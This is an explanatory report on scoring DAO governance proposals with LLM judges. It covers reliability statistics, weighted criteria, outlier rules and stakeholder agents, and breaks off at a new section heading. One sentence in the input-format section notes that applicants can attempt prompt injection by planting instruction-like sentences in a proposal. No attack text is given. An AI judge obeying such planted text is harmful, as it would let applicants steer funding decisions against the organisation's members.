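# Using large language models to score governance proposals: reliability, bias and manipulation

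## What it means for a language model to score a proposal

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Given a proposal, some criteria and an instruction to score the proposal against them, it continues with a score, usually with a few sentences of justification. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. In this report, a proposal is any written request for an organisation to fund, adopt or change something. Much of the research on scoring proposals with models concerns decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which publish their proposals, votes and results, though foundations and public bodies also receive proposals.

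A DAO is an organisation whose members vote on proposals, usually in proportion to the tokens they hold. Its rules are written as smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). These programs can also hold the organisation's money, called its treasury, and pay it out.

### A funding request from submission to payment

Suppose two developers request 60,000 dollars from the treasury of a DAO that runs an exchange for digital tokens, to build a tool that warns users about fraudulent tokens. The DAO and the request are invented, but the rules are ones that real DAOs use.

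The developers may not be allowed to submit a proposal themselves. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found only two that let anyone open a vote. Nineteen accept proposals only from members whose voting power exceeds a threshold, and thirteen only from designated, trusted accounts. Our developers own few tokens, so they persuade a large holder to submit the proposal for them.

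Members then argue about the request on the DAO's forum. One member says the budget is too high, and the developers cut it to $50,000. Some DAOs, including Uniswap and Aave, hold an informal poll at this stage, though a proposer can skip it.

Members then vote on the request. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) explains that the proposer writes the choices on the ballot, sets their order and may vote too. Half of the 48 DAOs count votes on the blockchain, where members pay a fee for each vote. The other half use Snapshot, a free platform that reads members' token balances from the blockchain but stores the votes elsewhere. Suppose 120 members vote. Two large holders with 350,000 tokens between them vote yes, and the other 118, with 200,000 tokens between them, vote no. The request passes if it meets the quorum,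 the minimum number of votes that the DAO requires.

How the developers get paid depends on where the vote took place. After a vote on the blockchain, anyone can trigger the contract, which checks the result and releases the money. Most of these DAOs impose a delay of one to three days first, but Pahari and colleagues found nine with no delay. After a Snapshot vote, trusted signatories who jointly control a wallet have to send the payment, and they can decline.

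### Why organisations want help

Balietti and colleagues analysed 127,281 proposals and roughly 51 million votes hosted on Snapshot between October 2020 and November 2023. A single organisation has fewer proposals to consider, but still many. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) collected 3,383 proposals from eight DAOs, including 890 from Balancer. About 14% were funding proposals. The largest category concerned liquidity parameters and the assets that a protocol supports, so a member who reviews every proposal might have to judge both a liquidation threshold and a developer's budget.

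Most DAO members don't vote. In *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics*, Meneguzzo, Schifanella and colleagues (2025) gathered 6,930 proposals from 50 DAOs and found a median participation rate of 4.16% of members. They counted any address that had ever voted or submitted a proposal as active, so turnout in a typical single vote is presumably lower. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports that about 64% of voting power was cast in a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain. Both figures could hold in the same DAO if a few dozen accounts owned most of the tokens.

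Low voter attention can let hostile proposals pass. The lending DAO Compound faced three in a row, and fewer votes went against each successive one. The first two failed, but the third passed in July 2024 by fewer than 50,000 votes, after 82% of its support arrived in the last 34 minutes. Pahari and colleagues think voters had probably come to expect failure and stopped bothering. Much of the appeal of an LLM judge is that it processes the third proposal just as it did the first.

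A yes/no vote records only a tally, not members' reasons, as Jansen and Verdot (2025) point out in *QOC DAO*. If our developers had lost, they would not know whether members disliked the idea, the plan, the budget or the timing. Jansen and Verdot instead want a score on each criterion, following the Question-Option-Criteria model, which breaks a decision into parts that people or programs can score separately. They also cite a system by Chen and colleagues whose recommendations, given with explanations, might raise turnout by around 40%. That estimate comes from simulations, and real members may well ignore the recommendations.

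### What goes in and what comes out

To score the developers' request, the model reads one long text containing instructions to score the proposal from 0 to 100 on each criterion and give reasons, then definitions of the criteria, then the proposal itself. Because applicants write the proposal, a dishonest one can try prompt injection, which means planting sentences in it that the model treats as instructions.

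Designs differ a good deal in what else they supply. Capponi and colleagues built theirs on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, which has since been superseded. Given a link to a Snapshot ballot, their system collects the proposal, the forum discussion, the pattern of votes over time and market data. The model must then choose the one option that will maximise the organisation's long-term growth and justify its choice. Jansen and Verdot ask for a number from 0 to 100 for how well each option, yes and no, satisfies each criterion. Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025) used a much sparser prompt to have models grade news summaries. It gave a definition of one criterion, three steps to follow and a form with room only for a score from 1 to 5.

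The model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word, part of a word or a few digits. Engineers call these pieces tokens, but they are unrelated to the tokens that carry votes. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the model can give the same proposal different scores under the same instructions.

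Temperature is a setting that controls how far the draw favours the likeliest piece. If $p_i$ is the probability of piece $i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the model is about to write the developers' score, each number is a single piece, and the probabilities are 50% for 70, 30% for 75 and 20% for 60. At temperature 0.5 these become about 66%, 24% and 11%. At temperature 2 they become 42%, 32% and 26%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of 70 approaches 100%. Haldar and Hockenmaier mostly used 0.6, the recommended default for the models they tested.

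If the model writes its reasons before the score, those reasons are also subject to randomness. It might write "the budget is detailed" or "the budget is high", and it then computes the score from text that includes whichever phrase it wrote.

The reasons printed in the developers' report need not be what caused the score of 70, though a reader will naturally assume they are. When the score comes first, the software draws it before the explanation exists. The output format of Capponi and colleagues lists the selected option before the justification, so if the model fills the fields in order, it is explaining a choice it has already written. Putting the reasons first helps somewhat, because they are then part of the text the score depends on. But the model still has the whole proposal as input, and quite different reasons might have led to the same number.

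Instructions can also dictate what an explanation mentions. *DAO-AI* prompts the model to include lessons from similar proposals and counts of forum sentiment in its stated reasons, so sentiment would appear there even if it had no influence on the choice. Capponi and colleagues call the resulting signals interpretable and auditable, which seems right in the limited sense that a reader can check the facts cited. Finding out whether a stated reason affected the score requires an experiment, such as halving the budget in the proposal's text, changing nothing else, and checking whether the score for cost changes.

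### Summary, score, recommendation, decision

*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) mentions LLMs that classify, summarise and draft proposals, and recommend votes to particular groups of stakeholders. When LLMs judge proposals, the most important factor is how much of the decision the organisation hands over to them, and it is useful to distinguish four uses.

A summary condenses the developers' twelve pages into one. It makes no explicit judgement, but it can mislead by omission. If it leaves out the developers' admission that there will be no security audit, members vote without that information. An advisory score adds a judgement, say 70 overall and 40 on security, and leaves members to decide whether 70 is high enough. With a recommended vote, somebody has already decided that, for instance by setting a cut-off at 65, and the member sees only "yes". A binding vote takes effect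 without any person approving it.

Some arrangements fall in between. Capponi and colleagues note that members of the Arbitrum DAO have discussed personal AI agents that would vote on their behalf. Such an agent's vote is final for the tokens behind it, but other members can still outvote it.

Advice can shift votes even when it isn't binding. Balietti and colleagues found that a choice the proposer had visibly backed received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than an otherwise similar choice. Where they could separate out the proposer's own tokens, these accounted for only about a third of the advantage. The finding is an association, and the researchers do not claim that the visible vote causes the rest. Still, a model's recommendation beside the ballot would be another public signal and could plausibly shift votes in the same way.

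When a vote is binding, the payment rules matter a great deal. In a DAO that votes on Snapshot, signatories can still refuse to pay as a last check. In a DAO that executes proposals on the blockchain with no delay or veto, a mistaken "yes" can empty part of the treasury before anyone reads the rationale. Pahari and colleagues found that 15 of 48 DAOs had no certifier, vetoer or other overseer who could stop a harmful proposal.

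Jansen and Verdot describe a three-stage path in which members first score proposals themselves, then AI agents score them and members decide, and finally the agents' result becomes the binding decision. Their own test replayed 102 past votes from one DAO. *DAO-AI*, which *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) calls the most systematic evaluation to date, also replayed old proposals. The models' answers didn't move any money in either study, so the studies provide little evidence of how applicants would behave when funding depended on those answers.

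### Consistency and validity

Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs, with nothing changed, give the same score. Validity is the degree to which the score measures what the criterion is about. A judge that gives every proposal 70 is perfectly consistent, but its scores are not valid because they don't distinguish our developers' proposal from a fraudulent one or a blank page.

A less obvious failure is for a model's scores to be right on average but vary widely between runs. If a request deserves 70 and four runs return 55, 85, 60 and 80, the average is exactly right, but an organisation that runs the model once, with a cut-off at 65, approves or rejects the request by luck. Haldar and Hockenmaier ask what agreement of 0.8 between a model and human judges can mean when the model's own scores agree poorly from one run to the next.

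Consistency is easy to measure by running the model again. Measuring validity requires an outside standard, and every available standard for a funding request has problems. Members' votes reflect token holdings as well as merit, and experts disagree. Whether the developers deliver the tool is informative, but this is known late and only for requests that were funded.

### Agreement beyond chance

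Most tests compare two sets of judgements, such as a model's and the members', and the obvious statistic is the percentage of cases in which they match. This misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is equal to chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

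If two raters each say yes to 95% of proposals and their answers are unrelated, both say yes in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both say no in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%. If they rate 100 proposals, each rejects five, and we want to know whether they reject the same five.

| Rejections in common | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.16 |
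| 3 | 96% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.00 |

If two raters each approve 95% of proposals and never reject the same one, they still agree 90% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is slightly below zero. If each approved half of all proposals, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8. A program that approves everything would agree 95% of the time with members who approve 95% of proposals, and its kappa would be zero. Such high approval rates are plausible for DAOs, since Balietti and colleagues cite acceptance rates of about 75% to 90% on early voting platforms. When both raters approve 90% of proposals, chance agreement is already 82%. Kappa is also unstable when rejections are rare. If two raters each reject five of 100 proposals, each additional rejection they share raises kappa by 0.21, so one or two proposals can largely determine kappa in a small sample.

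In its basic form kappa handles two raters and treats all disagreements alike, so 70 against 72 counts as heavily as 70 against 5. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure for any number of raters, and it can take account of how far apart their scores are:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between different raters' scores for the same item. $D_e$ is the average distance expected if the scores were shuffled at random among raters and items. The analyst chooses a distance that fits the scale. For yes/no answers it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch; for an ordered scale it grows as the scores move apart. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance, and Haldar and Hockenmaier give 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In a data set where people judged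 which of two chatbots had answered better, they found human accuracy of 82.7% against the majority view but an alpha between the human judges of only 0.478.

The raters can also be repeated runs of one model, in which case alpha measures consistency from run to run. Because $D_e$ depends on the spread of all the scores, a batch of very similar proposals can produce a low alpha even if no two runs differ by more than a couple of points on any proposal. For the judge that always answers 70, $D_o$ and $D_e$ are both zero and alpha is undefined.

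## Turning criteria, weights and scores into a decision

Scores on several criteria need a rule that combines them into a decision. The rule that Jansen and Verdot propose for DAOs grew out of a design notation that used no numbers. The notation comes from *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, a 1991 article by MacLean, Young and colleagues, who wanted people to be able to reason about a design and explain it to others, including those who would later maintain the system. According to AcaWiki's short summary of the article, a question in a diagram leads to several options, and lines join the options to the criteria for choosing among them. A solid line means that an option does well on a criterion, and a dashed line means that it does badly.

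Jansen and Verdot replace the lines with their scores from 0 to 100. Write $e(k,j)$ for the score of option $o_k$ on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ for the criterion's weight, which is above 0 and at most 100. The option with the highest weighted sum wins:

$$S(o_k) = \sum_j w_j \, e(k,j)$$

A DAO can simplify this further. The question is always whether to support a given proposal, and the DAO chooses its criteria once and reuses them. It can also fix the weights in advance, so that members or an LLM judge only have to fill in the scores.

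### A worked decision

Suppose the DAO from the previous section scores the developers' request for a fraud-warning tool on three criteria, with weights that add up to 100.

| Criterion | Weight | Fund | Do not fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of users | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Effect on the treasury | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Fit with the DAO's mission | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Weighted total, divided by 100 | | 64 | 58 |

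Funding wins 64 to 58. If the DAO swaps the first two weights, so that the treasury counts for 50 and protection for 30, funding loses 56 to 62, even though the scores haven't changed. The two options tie when both weights are 40. Mission adds 12 points to each side, so the decision depends on whether the DAO gives more weight to protection or to the treasury. Whoever set the weights may therefore have decided the outcome before the developers wrote their request.

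The "do not fund" column is hard to fill in because criteria such as technical feasibility have no obvious meaning when applied to not building a tool. A judge might score "no" as 100 minus its score for "yes" on each criterion. The total for "no" is then 100 minus the total for "yes", and the rule reduces to funding anything above 50. In the example, this would turn a 6-point win into a 28-point win. The column is more useful if the instructions define what happens after a refusal, for example that the money stays in the treasury and users rely on existing free tools.

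If the developers lose 56 to 62, they can see why from the scores, which they couldn't do from a yes/no tally. Their proposal scored poorly on the treasury criterion, so they can resubmit it with a smaller budget.

### What a weight has to mean

Weighted sums are a standard tool for public decisions, and analysts know a lot about how they go wrong. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns that inexperienced practitioners often ask people how important each criterion is and use the answers as weights. The guide treats this as invalid because a criterion can be very important in general even when the options hardly differ on it.

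Suppose nearly all requests to a DAO score between 60 and 70 on security but between 10 and 90 on value to users, and members weight security at 50% and value to users at 20%. Among these requests, security can change the total by at most 5 points, while value to users can change it by up to 16. Security therefore has less than a third of the influence of value to users, even though members called it the most important criterion.

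The recommended alternative is swing weighting. The DAO sets 0 and 100 at the worst and best levels of each criterion, then asks which move from worst to best matters most. Jansen and Verdot define a weight as the relative importance of a criterion, which invites the mistake of ignoring that range unless the DAO also writes down what 0 and 100 stand for. Without those definitions, an LLM judge would also have to score proposals on its own scale.

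A weighted sum also assumes that the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on a third. People who answer "it depends" when asked for a weight are often pointing out that this assumption is false. For example, members might accept less user protection for a lower price when the tool is secure, but refuse any such trade when it has a security flaw. Rewriting the criteria sometimes solves the problem, but otherwise the organisation needs a different formula.

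Even when the assumption holds, high scores on some criteria can make up for a terrible score on another. With weights of 50 for protection, 30 for the treasury and 20 for mission, a request that scores 100 on protection and mission and 0 on the treasury still totals 70. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting absolute minimums and removing any option that falls below one before calculating totals.

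The guide would also remove the treasury criterion from the sum. Analysts would add up the benefits, estimate the cost separately in money, and then ask whether the benefit is worth the price. This seems right for funding requests, because a judge that scores "effect on the treasury" from 0 to 100 may well give 40 both to a request for $50,000 and to one for $500,000. A DAO usually has many requests and one budget, and a yes/no test on each could approve more than it can pay for. The guide's basic method here is to rank requests by benefit per unit of cost and fund them in order until the money runs out. For this to work, the scale must be built so that a benefit of zero means "not worth funding".

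When public money is at stake, British government policy doesn't allow departments to pick the winning option by weighted sum, even a well-made one. They may use a weighted sum to cut down a long list, but must then use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist. DAOs aren't bound by this rule, but they can still follow the guide's advice to change the weights and see whether the result changes. This takes no further calls to a model once the scores exist.

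### Combining several stakeholders

Jansen and Verdot also give a formula for many participants, each with their own weights and scores. It averages everyone's weights on each criterion, averages everyone's scores on each criterion, and multiplies the averages:

$$S(o_k) = \sum_j \bar{w}_j \, \bar{e}(k,j)$$

Averaging stakeholders' weights and scores separately before combining them can give a badly wrong result. Suppose two stakeholders judge an option on two criteria. The first gives the criteria weights of 90 and 10 and scores the option 90 and 10 on them. The second's weights and scores are both 10 and 90. Each stakeholder's own weights and scores value the option at 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82. But the average weights and average scores are all 50, so the formula gives 50.

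If both stakeholders score the alternative at 60 on every criterion, each prefers the first option by 22 points, but the formula ranks the alternative higher. The formula can also overrate an option. If the weights stay the same but each stakeholder gives the first option 10 on the criterion they care about and 90 on the other, both value it at 18, while the formula still gives it 50.

The missing piece is the covariance between weights and scores, that is, how far the people who care most about a criterion also score the option higher on it. With weights written as fractions, for $r$ stakeholders,

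$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_j w_{i,j}\,e_i(k,j) = \sum_j \bar{w}_j\,\bar{e}(k,j) + \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(w_j, e_j)$$

In the first example the covariance is 16 on each criterion, which accounts for the gap of 32 between 50 and 82.

How much this matters depends on what the scores represent. If a score is an estimate of fact, such as the chance that the developers finish on time, it is sensible to average it across people and combine the result with averaged weights. The Government Analysis Function takes performance scores from evidence and subject experts, and asks stakeholders only for their preferences. If a score instead expresses how well an option serves the person scoring it, it is meaningful only in connection with that person's weights, and averaging the two separately loses that connection. The problem also disappears when everyone uses the same weights, so the formula is safe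 in the simplified design, where the DAO fixes the weights in advance, but unsafe in the more participatory one.

The obvious fix is to calculate each stakeholder's total and then average the totals, which gives 82 in the first example and 18 in the second. This assumes that one person's 70 means about the same as another's. It also rewards exaggeration. In a group of five, someone who values a request at 60 can raise the average by 8 points by claiming 100.

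Averages also hide how support is distributed. Each of these three requests has an average of 65 across five stakeholders.

| Five stakeholders' totals | Average | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 85, 80, 75, 70, 15 | 65 | 75 | 15 |
| 95, 90, 50, 45, 45 | 65 | 50 | 45 |

The median, the middle total, is much harder for one person to move. In the second row, the stakeholder at 15 could go down to 0 without changing it. This is useful if the low score is an attempt at manipulation, but harmful if the request would ruin that stakeholder. With a cut-off at 65, the second request passes on its median and the third fails, although two of the five stakeholders strongly support the third and nobody strongly opposes it.

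The DAO could protect the stakeholder at 15 with a veto, refusing any request that some group values below 20. But one badly instructed agent could then block everything, and a group could threaten a veto to bargain for money. A minimum on a criterion, such as at least 40 on security, is less open to bargaining because it isn't tied to any one group, but it is still sensitive to noise. If random variation in the model's scores gives a sound proposal a 5% chance of falling below the minimum on each criterion, and the errors are independent, five such minimums will reject it 23% of the time. It's probably better to set minimums only for one or two criteria where failure would be severe, and to score those more than once.

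None of these rules determines how much each participant's scores count. The averaging formula treats everybody equally, but Jansen and Verdot's plan for human members weights their scores by voting power, so splitting the decision into criteria doesn't reduce the power of large holders. In the invented vote on the developers' request, two holders had 350,000 of the 550,000 tokens. If they score funding at 80 and the other 118 members score it at 30, the average is 62 when weighted by tokens and 31 when every member counts equally.

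### Discarding outlying scores

As a defence against manipulation, Jansen and Verdot propose flagging scores that lie too many standard deviations from the community average (the standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average). The DAO could then discount or exclude the flagged scores. Jansen and Verdot give no threshold and report no test of the idea.

A score's distance from the average is poor evidence of bad faith. Suppose 20 people score a proposal's security. Eighteen skim it and give 80, and two read the code, find a flaw and give 10. The average is 73 and the standard deviation is about 21.5, so the two low scores are 2.9 standard deviations below the average. If the DAO discards scores more than two standard deviations from the average, it removes those two and the security score rises to 80.

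More generally, if a large group splits into two camps that each agree internally, the smaller camp lies more than two standard deviations from the average whenever it makes up less than a fifth of the group. The size of the disagreement doesn't matter, because a wider gap increases the standard deviation by the same factor. A two-standard-deviation cutoff would therefore miss a colluding bloc with a quarter of the participants, which is much more dangerous than a single eccentric participant.

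Small panels have the opposite problem, that the threshold may be impossible to reach. Let one score lie at distance $d$ from the average of $n$ scores. The other $n-1$ deviations must add up to $-d$, and their squares are smallest when they are all equal, at $-d/(n-1)$. The sample variance, which divides the sum of squares by $n-1$, is therefore at least $d^2 n/(n-1)^2$, and so

$$\frac{d}{s} \le \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

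With five scorers, the limit is $4/\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.79. In a set of scores of 80, 80, 80, 80 and 0, the 0 reaches exactly that limit, so a two-standard-deviation rule never removes a score from a panel of five. A score can lie two standard deviations from the mean only if there are at least six scorers. With ten or fewer, according to Statistics By Jim, no score can lie more than three away. A DAO that runs one agent for each of five stakeholder groups would therefore get no protection from the two-standard-deviation rule.

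Grubbs' test, described by NIST, the US standards institute, adjusts for this by using a cut-off that depends on the number of scores. For five scores at the usual 5% level, the cut-off is about 1.72 standard deviations from the mean, so the test would flag the 0 above. It would also flag the 79 in 80, 80, 80, 80 and 79, which is also 1.79 standard deviations out. The test assumes that the scores roughly follow a bell curve, which is an odd assumption for stakeholders chosen because their interests differ.

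The result of outlier removal also depends on whether the average and standard deviation count each voter equally or weight voters by their tokens. In the example with two large holders, counting voters equally puts those holders more than seven standard deviations from the average, so removing outliers would discard 64% of the voting power. Weighting by tokens puts no voter more than two standard deviations away, so no one is removed.

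The SFSA, a trade association of American steel foundries, discusses the same difficulty with small sets of laboratory measurements. If nobody can find a cause for the odd value, it recommends either running the analysis with and without that value and reporting any difference, or using the median. Either would suit a DAO better than automatic removal. Flagging an unusual score could still give somebody a reason to read the explanation attached to it.

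### One overall score or separate scores

If an organisation skips this arithmetic and asks the model for a single number based on a proposal and a list of stakeholders, the model has to do the weighing as well as the scoring, and nobody sees the weights it uses. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* that these hidden weights shift from one evaluation to the next.

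They tested this on group travel plans, where one itinerary has to suit people with different budgets, diets and mobility needs. They took five real requests, expanded each into versions for two, three, five and eight travellers, and made 60 plans of low, medium or high quality. They then produced 55 versions of each plan that changed only the presentation, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order, moving the evidence about a neglected traveller, or paraphrasing. Three models, Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored every version from 1 to 10 at temperature 0. Each model also scored the unchanged plan five times to measure how much its scores varied on identical text.

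For medium- and high-quality plans, the variance of the scores across versions rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. With eight travellers, it was about 2.6 times the variance between identical repeats. In one case with three travellers, changing only the order of discussion moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5, and DeepSeek's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. The variance did not rise for low-quality plans, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

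The next experiment used only Gemini, which gave identical scores to identical inputs. It compared the overall score, given after written evidence on five aspects of the plan, with three alternatives: scores on five criteria with fixed weights, a checklist of yes/no questions, and a satisfaction score for each traveller. Zheng and colleagues totalled the traveller scores twice, once with weights that the model chose and once with equal weights. The table gives the variance across versions for medium- and high-quality plans.

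| Method | 2 travellers | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 0.72 | 1.61 | 1.57 |
| Five criteria, fixed weights | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Yes/no checklist | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 2.22 |
| Each traveller, model's weights | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Each traveller, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

With eight travellers, fixed criteria and weights, the closest of these methods to QOC, had about half the variance of an overall score. With two travellers, the overall score varied least. Breaking a judgement into parts doesn't by itself make scores steadier, since the checklist varied more than the overall score at two, three and eight travellers. If a change in wording flips a yes/no answer on the checklist, the total moves by that answer's full weight.

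Separate scoring with many stakeholders is fairly well supported, at least for stability, but it is less certain that hidden weights explain why. An overall judge doesn't output its weights, so the researchers studied drift in the weights Gemini gave when prompted. In one plan for five travellers, Gemini shifted weight from well-served travellers to badly served ones, which lowered the score by 0.69 points compared with the score under its average weights for that plan. With eight travellers, drift typically shifted a score by 14% of the standard deviation across versions, and by 38% at the 95th percentile, but it explained only 2% to 7% of the overall variance.

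The comparison of methods supports the same conclusion. With eight travellers, replacing the overall score with a score for each traveller cut the variance by 0.61, and replacing the model's weights with equal ones cut it by another 0.24. Part of that second reduction is unrelated to drift, because equal weights also best average out errors in the individual scores. Across all three models, a plain paraphrase caused nearly as much variance with eight travellers (0.84) as reversing how the plan framed its trade-offs (0.93), and both variances grew at almost the same rate as travellers were added. I'd expect larger differences between the two if unstable weighting of stakeholders were the main cause.

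 Zheng and colleagues do offer a clear account of when drifting weights would matter. They treat the judge's score as $\sum_i (w_i + \eta_i)(u_i + \delta_i) + \epsilon$, where $u_i$ is stakeholder $i$'s true satisfaction, $w_i$ the intended weight, and $\eta_i$, $\delta_i$ and $\epsilon$ are errors in the weight, the satisfaction and the final score. If the weight errors add up to zero and are alike across $n$ stakeholders, with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$, they contribute

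$$\frac{n^2}{n-1}\,\sigma_\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

to the variance of the score. When everyone is equally satisfied, $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ is zero and drift does no harm: a proposal that every group rates at 70 totals 70 under any weights. If one group rates it at 95 and another at 20, moving the weights from 50/50 to 60/40 raises the total from 57.5 to 65, enough to cross a cut-off.

Under the formula, adding stakeholders doesn't necessarily add noise, because individual weights shrink as the group grows. Gemini's stated weights varied by about 5% of their size with two travellers and 11% with eight. If the weights average 1/2 and 1/8, this variation contributes roughly a third less noise with eight travellers, for a given spread of satisfaction. The larger shifts measured in bigger groups therefore presumably came from wider differences in satisfaction.

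Averaging many runs of an overall judge would remove random drift, but the result would still reflect the weights the model tends to use, which may not be the ones the organisation wants. Zheng and colleagues instead fix the weights before the model scores any plan, and score each traveller's satisfaction separately. Travellers whose needs are harder to meet get more weight. In their example, three travellers have satisfaction scores of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, and the first has by far the most demanding requirements. Equal weights give the plan an overall score of 0.72. The adjusted weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 lower it to 0.55, so the plan no longer scores well while failing the traveller whose needs are hardest to meet.

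With eight travellers, one setting of this method had a variance of 0.75, close to the 0.72 for equal weights. The researchers also trained a travel-planning model to maximise each kind of score. On 650 new tasks, the model trained with their method scored 7.07 on a measure of group benefit, against 6.50 for the model trained on overall scores, and also scored higher on fairness. Their full method also checks facts with software tools, so these gains can't be attributed to the fixed weights alone.

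Travel plans differ considerably from treasury requests, and a DAO would need to change the weighting rule before using it. Travellers have little reason to invent requirements, but a stakeholder group that knew demanding needs earned extra weight could raise its weight by listing more of them.

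## Agents that stand in for stakeholder groups

In the travel experiment, each request listed what every traveller needed. A funding proposal rarely lists the groups it affects, let alone what they want, so a DAO that wants one agent per stakeholder group has to supply that information itself.

In the second stage of Jansen and Verdot's plan, agents representing stakeholder groups would score proposals and members would decide. The system first identifies the groups a proposal concerns, such as community members, domain experts and affected users. It then creates one or more agents for each group, with a structured description of the group's perspective, concerns and values. The agents score the proposal on the DAO's fixed criteria, using its documents, earlier proposals, blockchain data and outside sources.

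### Who decides what the agents are like

For the developers' fraud-warning tool, traders and token holders are obvious groups to include. People who issue small but honest tokens are easier to forget, though the tool could ruin them by flagging their tokens as fraudulent. If the list of groups omits them, no later step adds them, and the final report will show more agreement than exists. Jansen and Verdot don't specify how the system finds the groups. A model could propose a list after reading the proposal, but the applicants wrote it and have little reason to mention anyone their tool might harm.

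Allowing "one or more agents" per group also leaves open how much weight each group gets, because a group with more agents counts for more in the average. Suppose the token holders' agent scores the tool at 40, while the agents for traders and for the DAO's own programmers each score it at 80. The average is about 67, which passes a cut-off of 65. If the DAO runs three agents for token holders, all scoring 40, the average falls to 56 and the request fails.

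Each group then needs a profile, which Jansen and Verdot allow a person to curate or the system to learn from past proposals and community interactions. A handwritten profile contains the writer's idea of the group. "Traders want low fees" may fit most traders but misjudge those who have just lost money to a fake token. A learned profile describes only the members who left a record, and in a DAO with low turnout they are a small and probably unusual part of the group.

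A single profile also represents a divided group poorly. Suppose 60% of traders would rate the tool at 90 and the other 40% would rate it at 20. An agent that scores "as traders would" might give the average, 62, which no trader would choose, or 90, which ignores the 40%. The DAO could run an agent for each camp, but only if it already knows about the split.

Jansen and Verdot describe a replay of 102 past votes in which each model worked through each proposal within the QOC framework, without stakeholder agents. Evidence on whether agents represent people therefore has to come from other settings.

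### Agents built from survey answers

An early test used participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) started from an online experiment in which 180 university students voted on 24 projects in Zurich, with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. They then had LLaMA-2 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, both long superseded, vote in the students' place. In one version, every agent was described only as a Zurich university student. In the other, each agent had a profile built from one student's survey answers about their district, their interest in nature, culture and transport, and how much district, type of project and cost mattered to them.

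The table compares the agents with the students in two ways. Individual overlap is the number of projects that both an agent and its student chose, divided by the number that either chose. With five choices each, sharing two projects gives 0.25 and sharing three gives 0.43. Two voters who pick five projects at random would average about 0.13. The second measure, Kendall's tau, compares the agents' overall ranking of the projects with the students', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

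| | Individual overlap | Match of overall rankings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no profile | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2, with profile | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4, no profile | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, with profile | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Profiles clearly helped, but even the best agents agreed with the students they represented on little more than two of five projects. The students' overall rankings under four voting methods matched one another at 0.81 on average, so the agents' 0.54 is well below what stable preferences would allow.

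Without profiles, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially those for bicycles, but the students did not. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's preference came from a stereotype of what university students like. Profiles reduced this bias but introduced another. Students gave nearly half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and the GPT-4 agents gave even more. The researchers think the students were also considering other people's interests. An agent for traders could make the same mistake and reject a security audit that most real traders would fund for everyone's benefit.

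The agents also differed from one another less than the students did. When voters could approve any number of projects, students approved anywhere from 2 to 24, while GPT-4's choices clustered tightly around a median of 5. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the average dissimilarity between its votes from 0.44 to 0.67 but barely changed the match with the students' ranking (0.39 to 0.37). The extra variety comes from random sampling, so it doesn't show which people disagree or what they disagree about.

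Newer models may well follow profiles less rigidly. But these agents had an unusually good source, since each profile came from the person the agent was supposed to match. Most DAOs would have much less information for building profiles.

### Training a judge on people's ratings

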